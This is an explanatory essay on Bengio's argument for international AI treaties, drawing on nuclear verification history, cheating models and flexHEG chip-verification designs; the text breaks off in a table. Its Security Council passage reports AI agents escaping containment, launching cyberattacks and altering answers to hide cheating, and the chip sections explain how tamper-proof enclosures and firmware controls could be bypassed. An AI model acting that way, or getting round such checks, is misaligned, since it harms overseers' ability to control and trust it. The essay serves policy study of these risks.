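# Bengio's reply to the objection that international AI treaties cannot work

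## What Bengio argued, and the nuclear history behind it

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems. Since 2023 he has publicly warned that such systems could become dangerous to humanity. On 9 July 2024, while chairing an international scientific review of AI safety, he published an essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which answers thirteen objections. One of them, which he answers in a single paragraph, is that international treaties on AI will not work.

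The essay is mainly about two kinds of AI that did not exist when Bengio wrote it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human experts at almost any cognitive task, and superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed them. Bengio is mainly worried that companies and states are racing to build both while nobody knows how to make them reliably behave as their developers intend. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips, and the amount of calculation they use is called compute. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A treaty would commit states to limit or supervise some of this activity. Each state would then worry about defection, which means another party breaking the agreement, usually in secret, to get ahead of those who keep it. Verification means checking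 compliance without relying on trust.

### The paragraph on treaties

Bengio begins by conceding that treaties are hard, but he writes that history shows they can happen, or at least helps explain why they sometimes fail. He thinks they are "an important avenue to explore" even without any assurance of success, because they might avert a global catastrophe. He does not claim that an AI treaty will work, so a sceptic who puts the chances low can still agree with him. He disagrees with people who conclude from the difficulty that nobody should try.

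He then names two of the conditions for success. The parties must have a common interest in the treaty, which here means avoiding human extinction, and they must be able to verify compliance. The common interest depends on governments truly understanding the risks, so he asks for more research and for syntheses of it like the one he was chairing. In the essay's section on the rivalry between the United States and China, he argues that the two countries have such an interest because an ASI out of human control would not be confined by borders, so both would lose. But he fears that leaders may treat a rival's supremacy as the more concrete danger, since centuries of war have made it familiar, and dismiss loss of control as speculation. By his own account, then, governments did not yet meet the first condition.

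Bengio calls the second a particular problem for AI, which is mostly software that people can easily change and hide. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying with a treaty has little reason to comply itself.

Bengio suggests moving the checking from the software to the chips. Under the proposals he describes, states could not hide the high-end chips needed to train AGI, and those chips would run only code approved by a mutually chosen authority. Very few companies supply such chips, so governments might be able to control them. For a concrete design, he points to a memo on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG).

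Bengio acknowledges the weak points. Someone might find a way to train AI with a tiny fraction of today's compute. Thieves might also steal the weights of a finished model and run or adapt it cheaply on ordinary chips, so he wants AI laboratories to adopt very strong physical and computer security. He thinks no single tool is sufficient and asks for several layers of protection. In the longer term, the countries of the Global South would also have to join. He thinks one obvious way to persuade them is to ensure that the treaty rules out using AI as a tool of domination and shares AI's benefits globally.

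Bengio says little about treaties in his reply to people who doubt them. He names only one historical case, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed. He reasonably presents it as an instructive failure, but readers who want evidence that rival powers can verify each other's compliance have to look at what came after it.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. President Truman had appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the country on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch presented the American offer there on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security", and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would have the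 right to do research on atomic explosives.

This monopoly was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess at the owner's intentions. The plan required swift and certain punishment, and Baruch insisted that no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its know-how only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

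Bengio loosely describes the Baruch Plan as a US proposal to share nuclear weapons research and development with the USSR. Baruch offered to give the know-how to an international body, in steps, after ratification, and he promised full information on the production of atomic energy. Only that body, the Authority, would have been allowed to do research on bombs, which would have been closed to both the Soviet and American governments. Soviet scientists might well have worked there, since Baruch wanted an international staff as far as possible, but both governments would have given up the weapon to a third party rather than shared it with each other. Bengio's own idea of an authority that decides what the chips may run is closer to the Baruch Plan than his summary of the plan is.

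The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. He proposed an outright ban, with all atomic weapons destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would set penalties under its own law, and the veto would remain. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) compare the two plans in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and the order of the steps mattered as much as their content. Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm first, while Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. That survey would have exposed Soviet secrets while the Americans gave up nothing comparable, and the United States could then have abandoned the plan with little loss.

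At least on paper, the two governments disagreed less about inspection than about some other issues. Drawing on Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway shows in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October 1946 that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested calling for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. When the Commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported the report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

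The lack of verification was only part of why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that its failure had more than enough causes. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. By mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have solved the underlying problem. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival, because it would have shown an enemy where to strike.

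Both of Bengio's conditions were missing, and even a perfect inspection device probably could not have made up for the absence of the first. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on the outcome of a single episode, and historians know less about the Soviet side of this one than the American. Still, it is an awkward example for an argument that is mostly about the second condition.

### Twenty inspections or three

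Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public alarm over fallout pushed them towards a narrower agreement, a test ban. Burr and Montford (2003) follow the talks through declassified American documents in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out which nuclear tests instruments could detect. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would pick up atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

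Underground tests were the hard ones to verify, because seismometers register earthquakes as well as bombs. When a signal was ambiguous, the Americans wanted to inspect the site, and the two governments spent years arguing over how often inspections should be allowed.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 20 visits a year, to sample a fifth of unidentified tremors | 3 |
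| Late 1961 | | none |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | | none |

According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy would have considered six or even five visits if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. The encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives seven as the minimum the Americans eventually said they would accept.

Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. The US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations in 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. The Soviets apparently thought Dean had offered two to four inspections a year, but Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. On 19 December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, but Kennedy knew of no American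 who had made it.

A better interpreter would probably not have saved the comprehensive ban, though. President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly because it would open Soviet society to outside observers, which was what Khrushchev disliked about it. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak. Inspectors sent to find out whether a tremor had been a bomb would have learned much else about the country, so the ban faced the same obstacle as in 1946, on a smaller scale.

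When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits. The negotiators turned to a fallback that the Western powers had proposed the previous August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without inspections, because each side could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. Underground testing continued and became routine, and France and China did not join the treaty.

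Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, two hostile powers reached a treaty by limiting it to what they could check from a distance. But the narrower treaty did little to slow the arms race, and Burr and Montford think it even helped the superpowers continue developing weapons. An AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can already observe might end the same way. Still, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, judged at the time that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one, even allowing for some cheating. Bengio's reason for trying treaties is similar.

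### Inspectors on the ground

Governments did come to accept foreign inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), written with AI in mind, gives the fullest account of how this happened. The widest inspection system grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept "safeguards", meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

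A state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each. IAEA inspectors check those accounts by counting and weighing containers, taking samples, attaching seals and leaving cameras running. They typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. They check many containers roughly and a random sample precisely, which gives the agency a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was only about $150 million.

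The inspection system had one major weakness, which was that it was designed to check the facilities that states declared, and several states built others in secret. Iraq came close to building a bomb through a secret programme, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world learned of it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement.

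Governments responded to Iraq with a stronger arrangement, the Additional Protocol. With some qualifications, it lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. But the IAEA still has no comprehensive way to find hidden sites on its own and depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. When Baker wrote, over half of the treaty's non-nuclear members had adopted the protocol, but many had not.

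Inspection between the superpowers came later. The first agreements to limit their missiles, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other remote surveillance because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, introduced on-site inspections, and the START I and New START treaties extended them to long-range weapons. The parties exchanged lists of where their missiles were, and each could make a fixed number of inspections a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty. Inspectors mostly counted things and measured their length. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The parties relied on satellites and spies to find undeclared missiles.

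Baker concludes that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. He acknowledges that there may have been failures nobody knows about, and the systems have rarely been tested. He finds only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while an Additional Protocol applied to it. The agency detected undeclared activity there, but not its details. No state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea announced its withdrawal and then built them.

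The missile treaties had a similar weakness. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this case as adequate monitoring, but the monitoring did not save the treaty, which the United States left in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and that treaty expired three years later.

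Governments that learned of cheating still had to decide what to do about it. Baruch had considered punishment central. Bengio's paragraph does not list enforcement among its conditions, although a chip that blocks forbidden code would do some of the enforcement itself, which nuclear inspectors could not do.

### What inspectors could measure

All of these systems depended on physical evidence. Uranium enrichment releases distinctive particles, explosions shake the ground, and a new missile needs test flights that radar can track. Negotiators made this evidence easier to read by requiring different types of missile to look different and by banning countries from interfering with each other's satellites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can independently check such measurements against objective standards, whereas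 AI has no comparable test that reveals a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to read the inner workings of neural networks directly, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Baker sees the same gap. He knows of no obvious AI counterpart to the uranium particle, and nuclear arms control never had to verify how anyone used information technology. Missile inspectors had to count the missiles at a base, whereas AI inspectors may need to find out what a building full of legal chips has been calculating without seeing the owner's code or data.

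Other differences also affect the common interest. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and have already spread it through the economy, so restrictions would cause far more disruption. A nuclear arsenal also gains little strategic value once its owner can retaliate after any attack, and they see no similar limit for AI. The negotiators of 1946 met after Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons could do. The dangers Bengio has in mind are harder to picture, and governments may have to act before anything comparable has happened.

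AI looks easier in one respect, because the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium. Inspectors can also count chips much as they count fuel rods or missiles. Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, calls his conclusion qualified optimism. He thinks that for rules on training that needs very large numbers of chips, the main obstacles could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators managed. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards.

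The qualification is demanding because states would first have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later, as they did with the IAEA's. Engineers would also have to develop a secure, affordable way to verify what chips have done without exposing secrets. Bengio's answer to the treaty sceptics depends on the same verification technology, which has no precedent in nuclear history.

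## Why a state might cheat or refuse to join

A treaty can fail even when governments can detect cheating. One party may think the gains from cheating are worth the risk of being caught, or may consider inspections too dangerous to accept. Sceptics have developed both arguments in some detail.

### The value of a small lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that an agreement to hold back from ASI would be unstable because a secret lead of a few months could be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

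Aschenbrenner's comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in ASI could give a similar military advantage, and that months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the side that was behind, because an ASI might locate every submarine, sabotage missiles with tiny drones or mass-produce interceptors.

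Bengio hopes that governments will cooperate once they understand how dangerous AI could be. Aschenbrenner expects that any government taking AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that economic and military supremacy is at stake. If he is right, the research and scientific syntheses that Bengio asks for could make governments race harder. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because one party could too easily break out of it and rush to build artificial superintelligence.

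Bengio thinks a ban on ASI would be fragile in the same way as a ban on all nuclear warheads, under which a state with a handful of secret bombs could overwhelm everyone else. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s do not reassure him because they were much less fragile. They left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated by building a few more would have gained little.

Aschenbrenner still sees a role for agreements. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years and spend part of it on safety. Once China and other rivals saw that they would lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of ASI, and the rivals would accept limits and safety rules. The result would resemble the treaty Bengio wants, but the winner would set the terms, and it would come after most of the danger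 that worries him.

A lead in AI might not be decisive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that militaries can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks. A stealth attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss dozens of warheads, which the victim could then launch. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published by AI Frontiers, questions whether winning would be worth it, since a race could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control or damage democracy in the winning country. These are good reasons not to race, but a government might still do so if it merely suspected that a lead would be decisive.

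### When inspection is a threat

Even a government that does not intend to cheat may have good reason to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when mutual limits would leave them all better off. They find the usual answer, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. But that access may also reveal the state's weaknesses, as Khrushchev feared during the test-ban talks.

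In one model of arms control, one state could arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to make secret arming too risky, but not so thorough that the inspecting state learns enough to prefer attacking, or building up its own forces, to keeping the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible. The problem is worse if the banned activity is quick, greatly affects the balance of power or looks like civilian work, and if other secrets are kept in the same buildings.

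The model also implies that if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, the two states could make a deal however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a violation at once and respond just as it would have done without a treaty, so the cheat would gain nothing from having signed. As long as both sides complied, they would save the cost of the arms race. This supports Bengio's emphasis on verification and answers part of Aschenbrenner's case, since a huge prize does not by itself make a treaty impossible.

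Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of arms races, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also ran his personal security, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

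Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. The great powers did limit large warships for over a decade, because spies could see the ships being built. Aschenbrenner cites the same naval treaties as a warning about disarmament during rapid technological change, but cheating on them was slow and visible, while he expects cheating on an AI treaty to be fast and hidden.

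The INF Treaty is the most encouraging case. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own plants. The trade-off between verification and secrecy was partly an engineering problem, and in the second round of talks the negotiators partly solved it with a narrower method. Inspectors would have access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

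AI seems a hard case by these standards, because the same chips serve civilian and military users, and one data centre may hold commercial secrets, model weights and defence work. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied, but both sides would have to trust it and believe that the other had not infiltrated it. They would need the same confidence in Bengio's chips.

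### A model of cheating

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the most explicit reply to the claim that AI agreements are unstable. They imagine two rival powers that have already signed an agreement. Each can keep it or secretly break it, and once one side discovers a violation, both race without restrictions. The agreement is stable if neither side expects to gain by cheating first:

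U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The 1 on the right is the value each government places on the agreement, which keeps the balance of power roughly as it is and avoids the major risks. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so a government with U(W) = 2 considers victory twice as good as the treaty. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through loss of control over AI or a destructive war. P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to cheat wins. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices immediately, and higher if the cheater can build up a lead in secret.

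Aarne and Petrie suggest U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. They base P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent, and they assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if P(W|D) is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, which is odds of roughly three to one. They think verification built into chips could probably expose a violation before the cheat's odds got that good.

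The result depends heavily on the inputs, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) | Cheating pays if the first cheat's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At U(W) = 4 and P(doom) = 0.1, a state can expect to gain by cheating even if the other side notices at once, because it still has an even chance of winning. That value of U(W) is within the range of 2 to 10 that Aarne and Petrie estimate for a government that valued territory and other resources in proportion to their amount. They chose 1.5 because they expect governments to care less about further gains than about keeping what they have. Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result because they assume that an arms race always destroys value overall. A government with U(W) = 4 would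 prefer an even race to the treaty, so better verification would not persuade it to sign.

Bengio's proposals correspond to terms in the inequality. A government that comes to understand the risks will estimate a higher P(doom). Verification lowers P(W|D) by exposing violations sooner, though the size of the effect also depends on whether the chips only report violations or also block them. Sharing the benefits of AI makes the treaty more valuable, which raises the 1 on the right. If it rose to 1.2, the limit on P(W|D) at U(W) = 2 and P(doom) = 0.1 would rise from 0.56 to 0.67.

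A state deciding whether to join faces much the same calculation, except that one side may already be well ahead. Aarne and Petrie argue that, given plausible values, even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, and that the weaker side could offer concessions to persuade it. With their example values, however, the leader would refuse, because its chance of winning is above the cutoff of 74 percent. To join, it would have to believe that P(doom) was above about 17 percent.

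### Where the model goes wrong

Aarne and Petrie also state a condition under which cheating is never worthwhile, however likely a cheating state is to win. Their condition is that P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but this does not follow from their inequality. If the cheating state is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1, and the agreement is stable only if P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only at U(W) = 2. Their threshold is higher than necessary for a smaller prize and too low for a larger one. At U(W) = 4, they would consider the agreement safe once P(doom) passed 0.25, but the correct threshold is 0.75. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 in their example.

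The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe matters more, because a modest change in how leaders feel about losing can break the agreement. As they acknowledge, a state would probably rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy everyone. Suppose U(W) is 1.5, P(doom) is 0.1 and P(W|D) is 0.7. If defeat is worth 0, cheating has an expected value of 0.945, and the agreement holds. If defeat is worth 0.3, the expected value rises to 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.026, and cheating becomes the better choice.

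They also treat P(doom) as fixed, but concede that a state that cheated and gained a large lead could give up some of it to make its AI safer. Aschenbrenner recommends that the United States do this with its lead. A government that believed him would see a large lead as a way to reduce the danger, so warnings about the danger would do less to deter it from seeking one.

A state might also cheat because it fears the other side will. Aarne and Petrie describe a stable agreement as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each wants to defect if it expects the other to. In a version where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0, cheating first is worth 0.945, and keeping one's word while the other side cheats is worth only 0.405. If both cheat at once and have even odds, each gets 0.675. With these payoffs, a government does better to cheat if it thinks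 the chance that its rival is about to cheat is above roughly 17 percent. Verification can help by giving governments less reason for suspicion, but an agreement with such a thin margin could collapse over a false alarm.

Nobody knows the true values in the model, and a state's decision depends on what a few leaders estimate them to be. The model is still useful against the flat claim that AI treaties cannot hold, because under it a sceptic has to believe in some combination of a very valuable prize, a low risk of catastrophe and slow detection.

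### The United States and China in 2026

The two governments' recent behaviour gives some indication of their own estimates. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text had "AI", but this is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean the talks were about ASI.

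Some analysts thought the dialogue mattered more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Others had expected little. Shortly before the visit, the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), although the rest of the headline cautioned against counting them out. The details were vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

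The next exchange was due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

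Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent described the most concrete result in an interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's report mentions no exchange of testing methods.

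Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips.

These talks could make either government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But neither has publicly accepted a limit on AI development that the other could check, and an outsider would find it very hard to verify that a human approved a military decision. The chip restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead, and in Aarne and Petrie's model a government that expects to win has less reason to join a treaty on equal terms. So far this looks more like the world Aschenbrenner predicted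 than the one Bengio hopes for, although the two leaders still discuss AI and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How Bengio makes the case now

In 2024 Bengio feared that leaders would dismiss loss of control as speculation. In an early 2026 interview published by Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), he said that some of the concerns had become more than theoretical over the previous year, and that growing evidence made him more optimistic about cooperation. He argued that an agreement is in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the others to follow some rules, and he compared this to managing nuclear risks.

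Bengio offered stronger evidence in his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, where he described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He said the AI race threatens every nation and that everyone loses it. He called for licences for the most advanced AI, proof of safety that independent experts could examine, and shared reporting of incidents. He also wants international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

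If everyone does lose the race, P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), and no government would want to cheat even if it could do so undetected. Governments that believed this would hardly need verification. Bengio acknowledged that trust within the Council is fragile, but he did not explain how one state would check that another was complying. His speech was mainly about the common interest, the condition that the events of 2026 had strengthened most.

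### What poorer countries would get

Aarne and Petrie's model has only two players, but most countries have no realistic chance of winning a race to ASI. These countries might stay out of a treaty for other reasons, such as attracting companies that want to avoid its rules. Their decision would depend much more on what the treaty gave them than on how quickly it exposed cheating. The model also counts keeping the current balance of power as a benefit of cooperating, but this is much less attractive to countries with little power.

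Such a bargain has a precedent. Aschenbrenner points out that countries accepted limits on nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology, though he adds that American military power ultimately backed the arrangement. Bengio's 2024 essay proposed a similar exchange for AI, and in his speech to the Security Council he argued that decisions affecting everyone should not be left to a small group in a handful of countries. He did not say what share of the profits, computing power or models poorer countries would receive. The terms the United States and China announced in September concern only those two countries.

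## How chips could verify a treaty

Within one country, a cloud company can check compliance for the government because it already sees how customers use its chips. Rival states may have no company or agency they would all trust with that access. The design Bengio points to would instead use a small, heavily protected processor next to every powerful AI chip to check compliance.

### Why chips

Bengio's plan depends on advanced training requiring many chips that only a few companies supply. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of the weaker H800 chips for its V3 model, an early sign that efficient developers may need fewer. When Petrie and Aarne wrote the paper, Nvidia had designed most of the AI chips in use, and the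 Taiwanese company TSMC had manufactured them. The paper adds that no single state had the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a government would have had trouble secretly making unrestricted ones on its own.

### Inside the device

The flexHEG memo on Bengio's website, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, is version 1.2, dated August 2024. Bengio's essay came out in July, so he presumably had an earlier draft in mind. The memo is short and mostly lists components and possible rules. The plainest account of how they would work together is an interim report from the same month as the memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024). David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the report, came up with the idea, and much of the later analysis comes from the same small group, so the judgements of what is feasible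 come from the designers themselves.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed casing, called the secure enclosure, with its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would have to pass through the guarantee processor, an arrangement the designers call an interlock. The processor could read this traffic, block it, or encrypt it so that only a chosen device could decrypt it. This would require little knowledge of the AI chip's inner workings, which is useful if the manufacturer keeps them secret.

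Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an H100 would need about 3 percent of its computing capacity to encrypt everything it sends over its fast links to neighbouring chips, and about 0.5 percent for its slower links to the rest of the data centre. They think the most promising place for an interlock that outsiders could add to existing designs is the network card, a separate component that data centres can already buy from other suppliers.

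The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. A fine conductive mesh would run through its walls, and cutting the mesh would change its electrical resistance. Other sensors would watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery would keep them running if someone unplugged the device. If the device detected a break-in, it would erase the secret keys it needs to sign statements that other parties would accept. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of voltage or by igniting a reactive material called nanothermite.

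The sealed casing is probably the weakest part of the design. Companies have sold similar casings for small cryptographic processors for decades, and nobody has publicly broken the four current models with the highest security rating. But AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the casing has to let heat out without letting tools in. The chips also need frequent repairs, which is a problem if nobody may open the casing. Meta's training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops.

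Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, but they cannot say how much effort each device would take. The effort matters because a state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to free many chips. If each took days of skilled work, the operation would be slow and hard to hide. A state that only wanted to steal a finished model, however, might need to open just one enclosure.

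### Who controls the rules

The rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software. Changing them would require cryptographic signatures from an agreed number of parties, k out of n. Suppose ten states each hold a key and seven must sign. Any four states could then block an update, but three could not, because the other seven could still approve it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect each major power to insist on a veto, which would prevent the others from ganging up on it. A veto would also let the government least worried about AI decide how strict the rules could be.

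An owner who disliked an update might not install it. The parties could not reliably switch the chip off remotely either, since the owner controls which messages reach it. The designers would therefore make each firmware version expire after a limited time, perhaps three months, measured by a clock inside the enclosure. The chip would then stop working until the owner loaded a new version or a renewal. The owner could carry the file in by hand, so the chip would never need an internet connection.

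Expiry would let a state with a veto shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew. It would have a strong motive to do this if it had secretly freed its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the parties, such as a majority, extend the existing version. But if too few signatures were required, a small group could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

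The chip could instead return to a fallback ruleset that nobody can revoke. One version would allow any calculation on a small cluster of chips but let the cluster exchange data with the outside world only very slowly, so that an owner could not usefully combine many small clusters into a large one. The fallback would protect ordinary users and limit the power of whoever writes the rules. But it would be hard to get right, because nobody could force owners to install a correction if it had a loophole.

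### Counting compute with receipts

The simplest rule to check is a compute threshold. The many chips used to train a large model constantly pass intermediate results to one another. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed "receipt" to every result, recording how much compute had gone into it, and the next processor would add its own share.

Suppose a treaty sets a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and two groups of chips have produced results that took 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Each result is legal, but if the developer tries to merge them into one model, the guarantee processors add up the receipts, get 1.1 × 10^26, and block the operation.

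Simple addition works only if the two results have no history in common. If both drew on the same earlier work, adding the totals would count that work twice. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each processor keep a separate figure for every source and use the highest figure it has received for each. In the following example the two totals are the same as before, but the merger is legal:

| Source of compute (in units of 10^25 FLOP) | First result | Second result | Merged result |
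|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Group B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
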